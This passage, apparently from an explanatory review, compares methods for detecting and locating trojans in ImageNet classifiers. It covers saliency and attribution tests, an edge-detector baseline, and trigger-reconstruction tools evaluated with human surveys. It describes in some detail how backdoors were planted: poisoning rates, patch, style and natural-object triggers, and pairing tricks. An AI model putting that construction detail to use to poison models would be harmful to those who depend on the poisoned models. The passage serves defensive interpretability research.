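The choice of input images explains part of the failure on missing classes. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so 50 random images have only about a 5 per cent chance of including one from the missing class. Denain and Steinhardt suggest that the model may process the other images much as a clean model does, since classes share most features and a network trained without backpack images still learns about straps and fabric from other pictures.

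They designed the test to be easy. Their clean models differ only by seed, whereas real models also differ in architecture and training settings, and three of the six trojans involve poisoning 30 to 50 per cent of the training data. A failure is therefore strong evidence that a method is insensitive to the anomaly, but a method that passes may still fail on harder cases.

### Recognising the images that set off the anomaly

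The localisation test supplies images that the detection test does not. For each subtle model, the experimenters take 40 normal images and 40 abnormal ones, such as images with the trigger or from the missing class, and calculate an anomaly score for each image. They use these scores to calculate the AUROC, the probability that a random abnormal image scores higher than a random normal one. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Denain and Steinhardt treat anything from 0.4 to 0.6 as indistinguishable from chance. The standard formula for two groups of 40 gives a slightly wider range, about 0.37 to 0.63.

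Denain and Steinhardt count an AUROC above 0.7 as acceptable performance. Only 31 per cent of the AUROCs exceed 0.7, and 54 per cent are between 0.4 and 0.6. These percentages make attribution methods look worse than they were, because seven of the eleven rows in the results are separate caricature layers. The four attribution methods exceed 0.7 in 36 of 56 cases, and the caricature layers in 13 of 98. Denain and Steinhardt also write that attribution methods are near random on most anomalies. That claim seems too strong, as only 15 of the attribution methods' 56 scores are between 0.4 and 0.6.

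Every attribution method scores at least 0.94 on trojans, but only two of the 33 scores on missing classes exceed 0.7. Both are for the Welsh springer spaniel, which the experimenters had expected to be the hardest class to detect because ImageNet contains so many other dogs.

A method can pass one of the two tests and fail the other. One middle layer's caricatures detect five of the six trojaned models, but their AUROCs on the same models are between 0.50 and 0.56. Detection only requires the visualisations to be unusual on average. If planting a trojan slightly changes what a layer responds to in every picture, the visualisations become more unusual on average, but those of pictures with the trigger look no stranger than the rest. Integrated gradients detect only one trojan but have AUROCs of 0.94 to 0.99. A good trojan barely affects how the model processes clean images, so its integrated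 gradients maps for the 50 test images look normal, but the map changes sharply when the trigger is present.

The maps may also have scored highly on trojans because they were explaining different classes. Each attribution map explains the class its model outputs, so on a stamped picture of a harvester, the trojaned model's map explains "tench" and the clean models' maps mostly explain "harvester". Anyone with the clean models could have flagged the same picture by comparing labels, without a saliency map. However, a different label doesn't always lead to a different map. A model that never saw spaniels must give them some other label, yet most of the maps scored near chance on missing classes. *CASE* (2025) offers a possible reason. It found that the maps from most of the saliency methods it tested did not differ significantly between class labels, except on DenseNet networks.

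Integrated gradients score 0.77 to 0.85 on the three models with weaker cues but only 0.42 on the model that always saw the printed number, which surprised Denain and Steinhardt. This model had never seen an image without a number, so it may have processed the "normal" images unusually as well, which could explain the low score.

For blurred faces, the two groups of images also differ in subject, since the abnormal ones all show harmonicas and faces while the normal ones can show anything. One caricature layer scores 0.28, well below chance, possibly because of this difference. Running an extra clean model on the same 80 images would show how much of the score is unrelated to the blurring.

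### What the distance measure leaves out

Neither test involves people looking at the visualisations, unlike some later tests on trojans. Denain and Steinhardt inspected examples themselves, and what they saw agreed with the scores, but a few examples aren't enough to tell how often a person would disagree with LPIPS.

Human judgements and LPIPS scores might differ in either direction. A person would investigate a bright square in the corner of one map even if the other 49 were normal, but that map would barely raise the average score, which is 1.04 if 49 images score 1.0 and one scores 3.0. Conversely, LPIPS might register a small, consistent change in the grain of a guided backpropagation map that people would dismiss as noise. People would also need to see the clean models' maps to know what is normal, and might struggle to keep twelve of them in mind.

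The number of trojans that guided backpropagation detects depends on the network inside LPIPS. It detects four of the six with AlexNet, one with VGG and five with SqueezeNet. Denain and Steinhardt describe their results as robust to this choice, which is true of the contrast between stark and subtle anomalies but not of the ranking of methods on trojans. With VGG and with SqueezeNet, guided backpropagation also detects one of the three missing-class models. This could be luck, since a false alarm rate of 8 per cent gives a chance of about 21 per cent of at least one false detection among three models.

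Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) warn in *Representational Difference Explanations* that two methods can get the same score on the paper's automatic metric while their explanations focus on quite different things. They recommend always looking at the explanations as well.

### Later comparisons between models

More recent researchers have mostly changed what they compare. Kondapaneni and colleagues compared two versions of a bird classifier, one of which lacked the concept "spotted wing". A standard method that explains each model separately produced indistinguishable sets of example images, none of them about wing spots. Such methods show the images that activate a concept most strongly, but a difference between similar models may only appear in weaker activations. Their method instead finds groups of images that one model represents as similar and the other doesn't, and shows those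 groups to the user. It recovered the missing concept. It also beat the standard methods on the automatic score, but that score counts pairs of images that are closer together in one model than in the other, which is almost exactly what the new method selects for.

Saliency maps can also reveal more when combined over a whole dataset. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) divide every image into the same regions and rank the regions by their typical Grad-CAM importance. They compare the suspect model's ranking with those of a model trained on balanced data and a model trained to predict the suspected attribute. In one experiment, nearly all the blond people in the suspect model's training data were women and nearly all the others were men. After allowing for the balanced model, the suspect model's ranking had a correlation of 0.96 with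 that of the model trained to predict gender. The correlation fell as they added more exceptions to this pattern to the training data. This is good evidence that saliency maps can track how much a model relies on an attribute, but the user has to name the attribute first, and the images must be roughly aligned.

The later design closest to Denain and Steinhardt's uses no visualisations. Berta, Danner and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, imagine a consumer authority that pays a company to train a model and then checks it for a trojan. The authority trains 14 clean and 14 trojaned classifiers of its own. The trigger is a whole category of unrelated images added to one class, not a patch. To compare two models, the authority runs both on the same images and measures how much their logits differ. It then sets a threshold on a suspect model's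 median distance from the clean models.

On ordinary test images, this method classified 26 of 28 normally trained ResNet-18 models correctly in each of two ten-class tasks, and all 28 when the models had mild adversarial training. Berta and colleagues chose their distance measure after trying many on some of these same models, so the scores may be slightly optimistic, but the method also classified all 28 correctly on two other architectures, including a vision transformer. None of the test images contained the trigger, so clean images can be enough to expose at least some trojans. The obvious next step is to compare logits on the 24 anomalous models from 2022. If that detected the models that the visualisations missed, the visualisations would be at fault. If it didn't, the 50 images probably contained too little information for any tool.

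All these comparisons depend on how much normal models vary, and the recent evidence is mixed. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) reports that models with the same architecture but different seeds had similar maps, with an average correlation of about 0.85 for LIME. But *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) found that vision transformers trained on identical data could have very different explanation patterns depending on the seed. Variation that wide would make the denominator of the anomaly score large, so a real flaw could easily go unnoticed.

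Clean models may also share flaws with the suspect. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme, describes "natural" trojans, which are exploitable shortcuts that models learn without an attacker, such as associating cows with grass. If all twelve clean models had learned the same shortcut, a suspect that relied on it would look normal. The programme's most successful approach was arguably trigger inversion, which reconstructs a trigger by working backwards from the model. Statistical checks of the weights were faster but worked best on small models with reference sets available. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) proposes another weight check, based on the finding that a trojan can correspond to a single direction in the model's activations.

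Denain and Steinhardt recognise that relying on clean models is a limitation. A large new model will differ from older ones in many harmless ways, and there may be no normal version to compare it with. They suggest testing instead for departures from a specification, which would require someone to write down what the model should and shouldn't respond to.

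## Twelve trojans in an ImageNet classifier, shown to sixteen attribution methods

The triggers in the 2020 study by Lin and colleagues were squares and other simple patterns, which have little in common with the flaws models learn in ordinary training. In 2023, Casper and colleagues built a more varied test bed by planting twelve trojans in one ImageNet classifier, including some triggered by everyday objects such as forks. They used it mainly to test whether synthesis tools could reconstruct the triggers from the model alone, but first they gave attribution methods the easier task of marking a trigger patch in an image that already contained it. Most methods did no better than an edge detector, which doesn't use the model.

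### Patches, styles and everyday objects

Casper and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it for two epochs (passes through the training images) with poisoned examples mixed in. They drew the target classes at random from ImageNet's 1,000, so nobody could guess a trigger from its target. The triggers are things most people would recognise.

| Trigger | Type | Works on | Target class | Success rate |
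|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji | Patch | Any picture | Bullfrog | 95.8% |
| Clownfish | Patch | Any picture | Albatross | 93.3% |
| Green star | Patch | Wallets | Orangutan | 98.0% |
| Strawberry | Patch | Red wolves | Goose | 92.0% |
| Jaguar | Style | Any picture | Vizsla | 98.1% |
| Elephant skin | Style | Any picture | Ice cream | 100% |
| Jellybeans | Style | Piggy banks | Ruler | 96.0% |
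| Wood grain | Style | Ladles | Capuchin | 82.0% |
| Fork | Natural feature | Any picture | Cicada | 30.8% |
| Apple | Natural feature | Any picture | Bucket | 38.7% |
| Sandwich | Natural feature | Any picture | Mobile phone | 37.2% |
| Doughnut | Natural feature | Any picture | Spoonbill | 42.8% |

The smiley emoji is a typical patch trojan. Casper and colleagues pasted a 64-by-64-pixel smiley into 1 in every 3,000 of the 224-by-224-pixel training images and relabelled those images "bullfrog". They varied its position and colours and added noise to its pixels, so the model couldn't succeed by memorising one exact block of pixels in one place. They also blurred the patch's edges. Otherwise the model might have learned to respond to the unnaturally sharp borders of any pasted square, and the smiley would be the wrong answer to what triggers it.

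The style trojans use style transfer, which repaints a photograph in the colours and textures of another picture but keeps its layout. The model labels any photograph in the style of the jaguar picture as "vizsla", a breed of dog. The poisoning rate was again 1 in 3,000. A style trigger has no location because it affects the whole picture.

For the fork trojan, the experimenters used a separate, pretrained detector to find training photographs that already contained a fork, then changed the labels to "cicada" without editing the images. They set the detector's threshold so that this affected about 1 image in 1,500. They chose objects that are not ImageNet classes themselves, although apples overlap with one class, Granny Smith.

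These rates are low. ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images, so each patch or style trigger appeared in roughly 430 of them and each natural feature in roughly 850. The earlier white-square example poisoned at least 5 per cent of the eligible images, 150 times the rate for the smiley.

Half of the patch and style trojans are universal, meaning they work on any picture. The other half are "class universal" and work only on pictures of one source class. A green star on a wallet makes the model output "orangutan", but a green star on a harvester should have no effect. Casper and colleagues included class universal trojans because some real failures come from a combination of features. To teach the model the combination, they matched every poisoned wallet picture with a correctly labeled picture of something else with the same star. Without those extra pictures, the model could have learned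 to associate the star with orangutans and ignore the wallet.

### Why the fork is the most realistic trigger

Casper and colleagues consider the natural-feature trojans the most realistic of the three types. Any network trained on ImageNet will learn to associate forks with food, because they appear together in the photographs. The fork trojan is the same sort of association, but it links forks to an odd label. The forks also vary in size, angle and lighting, whereas every smiley is a copy of one picture.

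Natural features were much harder to plant as triggers than patches or styles. They changed the label in only 31 to 43 per cent of cases, compared with 82 to 100 per cent for patches and styles. One likely reason is that a fork is often a small part of a photograph of something else. Another is that the detector must have missed some forks or scored them below the threshold, so the model also saw forks with correct labels during training. Even so, a 31 per cent chance of the label "cicada" is far above the roughly 0.1 per cent expected from choosing a class at random.

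Fine-tuning reduced accuracy on clean images by 2.9 percentage points, which is more than an attacker would want. The trojaned models that Denain and Steinhardt used lost at most one point, but this network carries twelve trojans at once. A preprint by Casper and colleagues reports more favourable figures, with a loss of less than two points and a success rate of at least 40 per cent for all but one of the natural features. In the conference version's table, the doughnut is the only natural feature that exceeds 40 per cent.

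### Sixteen methods and one edge detector

The attribution test used only the patch trojans, which have a definite location to check the attributions against. The experimenters ran sixteen methods from Captum, a library of attribution tools, on the ResNet-50 and on a VGG-19 with the same patch trojans.

Ten of the methods use gradients or similar signals passed backwards through the network. Five of these appeared in the earlier tests or are closely related to methods that did: the plain gradient (called "saliency" in Captum), guided backpropagation, deconvolution, guided Grad-CAM and integrated gradients. Input × gradient multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value. Layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLift divide the output score among the network's units layer by layer, back to the pixels, and DeepLift does this relative to a reference picture. Gradient SHAP and DeepLift SHAP average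 over several reference pictures.

The other six methods change the input and record how the output changes. They include occlusion, feature ablation and LIME, which Lin and colleagues also tested. Feature permutation replaces a group of pixels with the corresponding pixels from other pictures. Shapley value sampling and KernelSHAP both estimate the Shapley value, a quantity from game theory. Here it is the average change in the output when a given part of the picture is added, taken over every possible order of adding the parts one at a time.

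In principle, this average solves the problem deletion tests have when either of two features is enough for the label. If either half of the smiley is enough for "bullfrog", the half added first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each half gets 1/2 on average.

Casper and colleagues compared each map with the trigger's mask. Their score is the Pearson correlation across all the pixels of a picture, over 100 pictures. With a mask of ones and zeros, the correlation has a simple form:

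r = (a_in − a_out) / s × √(q(1 − q))

Here a_in and a_out are the map's average values inside and outside the trigger, s is the standard deviation of the whole map, and q is the share of the picture that the trigger covers. A patch 64 pixels wide covers about 8 per cent, so the square root in the formula is 0.27. The score is 1 for a map that is uniformly bright on the trigger and uniformly dark elsewhere, and 0 for a map whose average brightness is the same inside and outside the trigger.

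A correlation of, say, 0.1 is hard to interpret without a baseline, which the edge detector provides. Suppose it marks 20 per cent of the pixels in the patch, because a smiley has crisp features, and 10 per cent of the pixels elsewhere. Its score is then about 0.09, although it uses no information about the model. An attribution method with the same score might be detecting only that the patch is visually busy. Adebayo and colleagues had already shown that some saliency maps look like the output of an edge detector, and this test measures how much the methods add beyond edge detection.

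Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. Saliency, feature ablation, feature permutation, LIME and Shapley value sampling beat it on average, but Casper and colleagues call the improvements relatively modest. The other ten methods, KernelSHAP and nine that use gradients, did not beat it even on average. KernelSHAP and Shapley value sampling both estimate Shapley values, so their results probably differ because of their approximations or how they group the pixels.

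The conditions favoured the tools. Every picture already contained the trigger, which was large, conspicuous and, on the ResNet-50, nearly always effective. A person who looked at a few of the pictures would probably notice the smileys without an attribution map. Casper and colleagues similarly argue that, for someone who already has the relevant data, studying how the network handles it may work at least as well as using an interpretability tool.

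The result is compatible with the 2022 test by Denain and Steinhardt, in which integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM were all very good at telling pictures with a trigger from pictures without one. That test only required a map to look unusual compared with the clean models' maps, and a map can change a great deal when someone adds a smiley but still be brightest somewhere else.

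The summaries of this experiment differ in strength. On the benchmark's website, Casper and colleagues write that some methods beat the edge detector, "but not by much", and that this doesn't necessarily make the others useless. Casper is harsher in the abstract of his 2024 thesis, *Practical Diagnostic Tools for Deep Neural Networks*, where he writes that most methods "consistently fail" to identify the triggers better than the edge detector. Fifteen of the sixteen methods were not consistently better than the edge detector, but five of those fifteen showed modest gains, so they did not consistently fail to beat it.

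### Is correlation with a filled mask fair?

Because the mask is a solid block, maps score higher when they fill in the trigger. A map showing only a perfect outline of the 64-pixel patch, two pixels wide, would have a correlation of 0.34 with the mask. A uniform blob 104 pixels wide, centred on the patch and covering more than two and a half times its area, would score 0.57. Yet the outline contains no false marks, and someone looking at the two maps would probably find it at least as useful.

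Gradient methods often mark outlines and scattered points. Lin and colleagues, for example, saw plain backpropagation trace the edges of large squares on VGG-16. Occlusion hides a whole window at a time, so its maps show broad, filled regions. Part of its lead may therefore come from the shape of its maps rather than better information about the model. But the outline in the example would still easily beat the edge detector's 0.09, so scoring that favors filled shapes can't by itself explain why nine gradient methods failed. Their maps must also have had substantial marks outside the trigger, or positive and negative values that cancelled out.

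Cancellation is a serious possibility because the maps could have values from −1 to 1 and gradients inside a trigger may have both signs, as in the earlier checkerboard example. If those values averaged 0 and the rest of the map was blank, the correlation would be 0 even though the map marked only the trigger. Using their BackX benchmark, Yang and colleagues found that all three gradient-based methods they tested located triggers better with absolute values on each of three image collections, including ImageNet. Integrated gradients and its relatives depended less on this choice, especially when the images were dark.

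The results of the sixteen-method test fit this explanation. Captum's saliency method, which returns absolute gradients by default, was the only gradient method to beat the edge detector on average. One case doesn't prove the explanation, but rescoring the other nine methods with absolute values would take little work. Until someone does, the experiment is better evidence about these methods in their standard form than about whether gradients contain the information.

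The class-universal patches raise a different problem, because a correct map could highlight more than the patch. The model should output "orangutan" only when it detects both a green star and a wallet, but the mask contains only the star, so any brightness on the wallet lowers the score. If the 100 pictures included such cases, the test penalised some correct maps. The smiley and the clownfish work on any picture, so this can't affect them. Separate scores for the four patches would show how much it matters.

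### Occlusion's opposite results

Lin and colleagues tested occlusion in 2020, and its overlap with 60-pixel trigger squares at random places was only about 0.1 on VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Casper and colleagues, who had more success with occlusion in 2023, write that they knew of no earlier debugging test of attribution methods that included it, and so had no result to compare with theirs. Their patches were slightly larger and also appeared at random places during training, and their networks were a ResNet-50 and a close relative of VGG-16. Trigger size and choice of network are therefore unlikely to explain the difference between the two results.

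Occlusion also did well in at least one 2020 test. On ResNet-50 with 20-pixel squares at random places, it had the highest overlap of the seven methods, 0.68, and repairing its box restored the true label in 92 per cent of cases. Any explanation of its poor results has to account for why it failed on large squares in particular.

The metric could be responsible in two ways. The 2020 data are evidence against one of them, that stray marks far from the trigger stretched the detected boxes. Such marks could have sharply reduced the overlap while hardly affecting a correlation. But a stretched box still contains the trigger, so repairing the image inside it should have restored the true label. Lin and colleagues report that this happened in only 9 per cent of cases on VGG-16 and 15 per cent on ResNet-50, so most of the boxes must have left out a large part of the trigger.

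The other possibility is that occlusion marked a small spot inside the trigger. A box of about 19 by 19 pixels inside a 60-pixel square gives an overlap of 0.10. Repairing a tenth of the trigger would rarely restore the label, which matches the low recovering rates. Yet the correlation between that spot and the full mask is 0.31, well above what an edge detector is likely to achieve. The same map could therefore fail both of the 2020 measures and pass the 2023 test. The published averages are also consistent with most of the boxes missing the trigger, in which case the correlation would have been poor too.

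The triggers also differed in a way that probably matters. Those in 2020 were plain grey-scale squares, which look much the same with a piece hidden. The 2023 patches were pictures of recognisable things, and covering the eyes of a smiley may remove a feature the model relies on. The poisoning rates were very different too, but Yang and colleagues found that the rate had only a limited effect on how well attribution methods located a trigger. This evidence is indirect because they did not test occlusion.

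The window settings may also have differed. Lin and colleagues used the defaults, and Casper and colleagues don't give a window size. If Casper's window was about the size of the patch and moved in small steps, it would have covered nearly the whole smiley at some point, producing a broad peak there in the map. A small window with large steps could have produced the 2020 failures even with the same model.

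The most plausible explanation combines these differences. A picture is harder to recognise from a fragment than a grey square is, and a partial match raises the correlation score. The two groups could check the effect of scoring without training anything by exchanging their saliency maps and applying both measures to each set. Testing the effect of the window would require new runs on a grey square and a smiley of equal size.

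Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion is known to struggle with small features, large features and sets of features. The choice of window size therefore matters, but the best size depends on the size of a trigger that the engineer hasn't found yet. Trying several sizes is slow, because every position of every window requires another run of the network, and the resulting maps may disagree.

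## Feature-synthesis tools asked to reconstruct unseen triggers

In the main experiment of their 2023 paper, Casper and colleagues tested nine synthesis tools on the ResNet-50 with twelve trojans. The tools had access to the model and the target class of each trojan, but not to any picture containing the trigger. For the fork trojan, the only clue was that some feature makes the model output "cicada". People then looked at the images each tool constructed and tried to pick the trigger from eight options. They were right 47 per cent of the time with the best single tool, and 49 per cent when they saw all nine tools' images together.

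For the class-universal trojans, every tool except feature visualisation used pictures of the source class, such as wallets for the green star trojan, as an additional clue.

### Seven existing tools

Seven of the nine tools came from earlier research. One of them, TABOR, runs the stamping formula backwards. Whoever plants a trojan chooses the mask M and the pattern Δ. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *TABOR*, treat both as unknowns and search for values that make the model output the target class y for ordinary pictures x:

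minimise over M and Δ: L(f((1 − M)·x + M·Δ), y) + penalties

Here f is the model, and the loss L is small when the model's output is close to y. The search always returns something, even for a clean model, because many meaningless patterns can push a classifier towards a given class. Guo and colleagues examined such false solutions in a road-sign classifier and designed four penalties to exclude them:

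- The first penalises large triggers.
- The second penalises scattered ones.
- The third applies if the model fails to give the picture's true label after TABOR blanks out the trigger region. This excludes triggers that work by hiding the object.
- The fourth applies if the trigger alone, without the rest of the picture, doesn't produce the target class. This helps trim away parts of the trigger that have no effect.

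The third penalty suits the assumption that a trigger is a simple shape or symbol in a corner. But the smiley appeared at random places during training, where it could cover the object, and a style trigger has no location. Casper and colleagues reproduced the original results on small triggers before adjusting the settings for their own trojans. For the style trojans, they used a uniform mask so that the reconstructed trigger could cover the whole picture.

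Four of the tools are versions of feature visualisation. *Feature Visualization* (2017) explains that optimising the pixels directly doesn't work well, because the result is mostly fine-grained noise that the network responds to strongly and people can't interpret. A common remedy is to describe the image in some other way and optimise that description. The Fourier versions build the image from waves of different widths and adjust the strength of each wave, with a scaling that keeps the finest waves from dominating. The CPPN versions use a compositional pattern-producing network, a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour:

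(x, y) → (red, green, blue)

The optimiser changes the weights of a network that maps pixel coordinates to colours, instead of changing the pixels directly. Neighbouring pixels have nearly the same coordinates and so tend to get similar colours, which favours smooth shapes. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) points out that the way an image is parameterised can change the result considerably even when the objective stays the same, because it makes some images easier for the optimiser to reach and rules others out.

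For both kinds of image, one version maximises the logit of the target class. The other visualises ten neurons, chosen for their influence on the target class, from the layer just before the logits.

The adversarial patch method, which comes from security research, optimises the pixels of a small patch. At each step it randomly transforms the patch and pastes it at a random place in a different picture, so the patch can't depend on one background. It also penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, which discourages noise.

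Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, kept this training procedure but replaced the pixels with an image generator called BigGAN. A generator turns a list of numbers into a realistic picture through a stack of layers. Their method leaves the generator's weights alone and optimises a change δ to the activations inside it:

minimise over δ: average of L(f(picture with the patch from δ), y) + smoothness penalty

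The average is over pictures, transformations and places. The patch comes from a generator trained on photographs, so it tends to contain things a person can describe. In one example, a conventional patch and a generator's patch each made an ordinary ResNet-50 label bees as flies. The conventional patch looked like noise, while the generator's patch contained coloured circles. The experimenters guessed that any coloured circles might work and pasted a traffic light into a photograph of a bee. The model gave "bee" a probability of 55 per cent before the change and "fly" a probability of 97 per cent after it.

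Pasting in a picture of the target class is far less effective. When Casper and colleagues used small photographs of the target class as patches, the model gave that class an average probability of only 0.24 per cent. A patch that works must contain something that affects the model much more than an ordinary example of the class does. The 2023 paper calls these patches robust feature-level adversaries and the original method RFLA-Perturb.

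### A fine-tuned generator and a search through photographs

Casper and colleagues built the other two tools themselves, as variants of RFLA-Perturb. The first, RFLA-Gen, fine-tunes the generator's weights instead of changing its activations. The fine-tuned generator can then produce any number of different patches, whereas RFLA-Perturb needs a new optimisation for each one. A later version, RFLA-Gen2, was an entry in the 2024 competition.

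The second, SNAFUE (Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings), gives the user real photographs. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, describe the procedure in detail:

1. Make ten synthetic patches for the target class by changing the activations of a generator, much as in RFLA-Perturb.
2. Run these patches and a large collection of photographs through the model under test, and record the activations in the layer before the logits. This list of activations is the picture's embedding. The collection held 265,457 pictures by their count, although the sources they list add up to about 245,000.
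3. Reduce the weight of any activation that varies widely among the synthetic patches. If an activation averages 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, its weight is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. If the standard deviation is larger than the average, the weight is zero.
4. Compare the embeddings by cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Keep the 300 photographs most similar to any synthetic patch, but leave out those for which the target class is among the model's ten most likely labels.
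5. Paste each of the 300 into 50 source pictures at random places, and keep the ten that raise the probability of the target class most.

The exclusion in step 4 stops SNAFUE from returning pictures of the target class, and step 5 is an intervention that tests each photograph on the model. SNAFUE can reuse the photographs' embeddings for every new target, so it needs much less compute than pasting all of the photographs into test pictures.

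The method also multiplies each synthetic patch's embedding by a number that reflects how well the patch fooled the model. In the published formulas, this has almost no effect, because multiplying an embedding by a positive constant doesn't change its direction, so its cosine similarities stay the same. It affects only the least successful patch, whose multiplier is zero.

SNAFUE can't find a trigger if the collection contains nothing like it, and it may miss one that is there. When Casper and colleagues added the four patch triggers to the collection, the actual trigger was among the final ten pictures in only two of the four cases. In other tests, SNAFUE did not fully exclude the target class. For example, a search for patches that would make a hippopotamus look like an Indian elephant returned African elephants.

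### A thousand people and eight options

Each method produced 100 images for each trojan, and the experimenters kept the ten with the best loss. The loss measures an image's effect on the model, so these ten aren't necessarily the ones a person would find clearest.

There were ten surveys, one for each of the nine tools and one that combined the images from all of them. Each survey went to 100 paid participants, and nobody could take more than one, since the first would have revealed the answers to the others. Each survey had one question per trojan and an attention check with an unmistakable picture. The experimenters discarded the responses of anyone who failed the check.

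The eight options were pictures for the patch and style trojans and words for the natural features. The experimenters made the questions moderately difficult by choosing wrong options that resembled the trigger in colour or meaning.

Random guessing would be right one time in eight, or 12.5 per cent. The standard error of a proportion p among 100 people is √(p(1 − p)/100), which is at most 5 percentage points. A score of 60 per cent on one trojan is therefore well above chance, while a score of 18 per cent might be luck.

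The table gives the share of correct answers, averaged over the four trojans of each type.

| Tool | Patch | Style | Natural feature | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Fourier, inner neurons | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| Fourier, target output | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| CPPN, inner neurons | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| CPPN, target output | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Adversarial patch | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
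| RFLA-Perturb | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| RFLA-Gen | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| All nine together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

Some of the correct answers must have been guesses. If a share k of the participants recognised the trigger and the rest guessed at random among the eight options, the share of correct answers would be k + (1 − k)/8. With all nine tools, that share was 0.49, so k = (0.49 − 0.125)/0.875, or about 42 per cent. The same calculation gives 39 per cent for RFLA-Perturb alone.

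Results varied widely between trojans, which the averages don't show. With RFLA-Perturb, 99 per cent of people identified the sandwich but only 10 per cent identified the strawberry. The two RFLA tools work in similar ways, but their results also differed sharply. RFLA-Perturb scored 98 per cent on the fork and 93 per cent on the clownfish, while RFLA-Gen scored 1 and 10 per cent. RFLA-Gen did far better on the strawberry, with 69 per cent.

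This variation makes the ranking of the tools uncertain. RFLA-Perturb is 10 points ahead of the CPPN visualisation of the target output, but the gap varies widely from trojan to trojan. If we treat the twelve trojans as a sample, the gap's standard error is also about 10 points, so a different twelve could easily reverse the order. We can be more confident that the Fourier visualisations failed, because they were close to chance on nearly every trojan.

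Casper and colleagues conclude that synthesis tools "do more with less" than attribution methods, which struggled even on pictures containing the trigger. The claim is plausible, but the results have no common scale, because the attribution experiment measured the correlation between an attribution map and a mask of the trigger, while the synthesis experiment measured whether people recognised the trigger.

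### Do realistic images help?

*Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* suggests understanding the differences between the tools in terms of their priors, or built-in tendencies to produce certain kinds of image. TABOR has a weak prior, so it can return almost any pattern, and its images looked essentially like random noise. The RFLA tools have a strong prior because they use a generator that mostly produces photo-like images. The organisers expected strong priors to help because people can recognise all the triggers.

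Two comparisons in the results come close to testing this. The Fourier and CPPN visualisations of the target output have the same objective and differ mainly in how they represent the image, yet the average score is 12 per cent for Fourier and 37 per cent for CPPN. The adversarial patch method and RFLA-Perturb both optimise a patch over random images and positions. The adversarial patch method, which works through pixels, averages 30 per cent, while RFLA-Perturb, which works through a generator, averages 47 per cent.

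Nearly all of the second improvement comes from the natural features, where the score rises from 25 to 80 per cent. For the patch trojans it rises only from 48 to 51. This difference makes sense if the generator is good at drawing objects that appear in photographs. But the strawberry's score fell from 49 to 10 per cent, which doesn't fit that explanation, since a strawberry is surely no harder to draw than an apple.

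A strong prior can also mislead users. *Feature Visualization* warns that when a learned prior makes an image realistic, it may be unclear which parts came from the model under study and which from the prior. If the model responds to anything yellow and round, the generator might draw a lemon, leading a user to conclude wrongly that the model responds to lemons specifically. SNAFUE reduces this risk because it tests real photographs on the model, though its user still has to work out which property of the photographs matters. In one search, the ten pictures shared brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass, and Casper and colleagues couldn't tell which of these was responsible.

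The natural features were the easiest triggers to identify with both RFLA tools and SNAFUE, even though they were the least effective triggers. This may be because a synthesis tool can make a fork large and clear, while forks in photographs seldom are. The model may therefore associate forks with cicadas more strongly than the trigger's success rate of 31 per cent suggests. The form of the questions may also have contributed, since a vague image may be easier to match to the word "fork" than to one particular picture.

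### Inner neurons and dormant triggers

Casper and colleagues report that visualising inner neurons helped people less than visualising the target output. They think this is most likely because the network recognises a trigger through a pattern of activity across many neurons rather than through a single one, and because images of several neurons also show many irrelevant features. They didn't test either explanation. *Feature Visualization* gives the first some independent support. It shows a neuron that responds to cats, foxes and cars, and suggests that single neurons may not be the right units for understanding a network.

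The finding depends on the CPPN images, where the average score was 24 per cent for inner neurons and 37 per cent for the target output. With Fourier images, both were at chance. With CPPN images, the inner neurons did somewhat better on five of the twelve trojans, but the target output did much better on several of the others, such as the smiley (97 against 31 per cent). The software also sometimes failed to produce an image of an inner neuron, and participants saw a plain grey square instead. This must have lowered the inner neurons' scores for reasons unrelated to what the neurons represent.

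The way the experimenters selected neurons may have been a further disadvantage. They ran ordinary validation pictures through the model, doubled one neuron's activation at a time, and kept the ten neurons that raised the target logit most on average. Since the logit is a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, a neuron's score is its weight multiplied by its average activation on ordinary pictures. A neuron that responds only to the trigger would have an average activation near zero. For example, if its weight is 2 and its average activation is 0.01, it scores 0.02, and would rank below a neuron with a weight of 0.5 and an average activation of 0.4, which scores 0.2. Yet if the first neuron's activation rises to 3 when a smiley is present, it adds 6 to the "bullfrog" logit. This procedure therefore tends to miss neurons dedicated to the trojan, if there are any. Ranking the neurons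 by weight alone, or by highest activation, would be a simple check.

### All nine tools together

The combined survey had the highest average, but its lead of one or two points over RFLA-Perturb isn't statistically significant. Casper and colleagues argue that tools with different priors give a more complete picture when used together, and that researchers should build a toolbox instead of looking for a single best method.

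The results support part of this argument. For each of the eight patch and natural-feature trojans, at least one tool scored 69 per cent or more. If someone could always choose the best tool for the trojan at hand, the average over all twelve would be about 72 per cent. (This is slightly optimistic, because picking the highest of nine scores also picks up some luck.)

But people who saw all nine sets of images at once did much worse than that. The combined survey scored lower than the best single tool on all twelve trojans. For the doughnut, RFLA-Gen alone scored 86 per cent and the combined survey scored 45. Participants can't tell which set to trust, and the misleading sets can outnumber the accurate one. A toolbox would be more useful with a way to check its candidates, such as pasting a photograph of each suspected object into ordinary pictures and recording the model's output.

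### The style trojans

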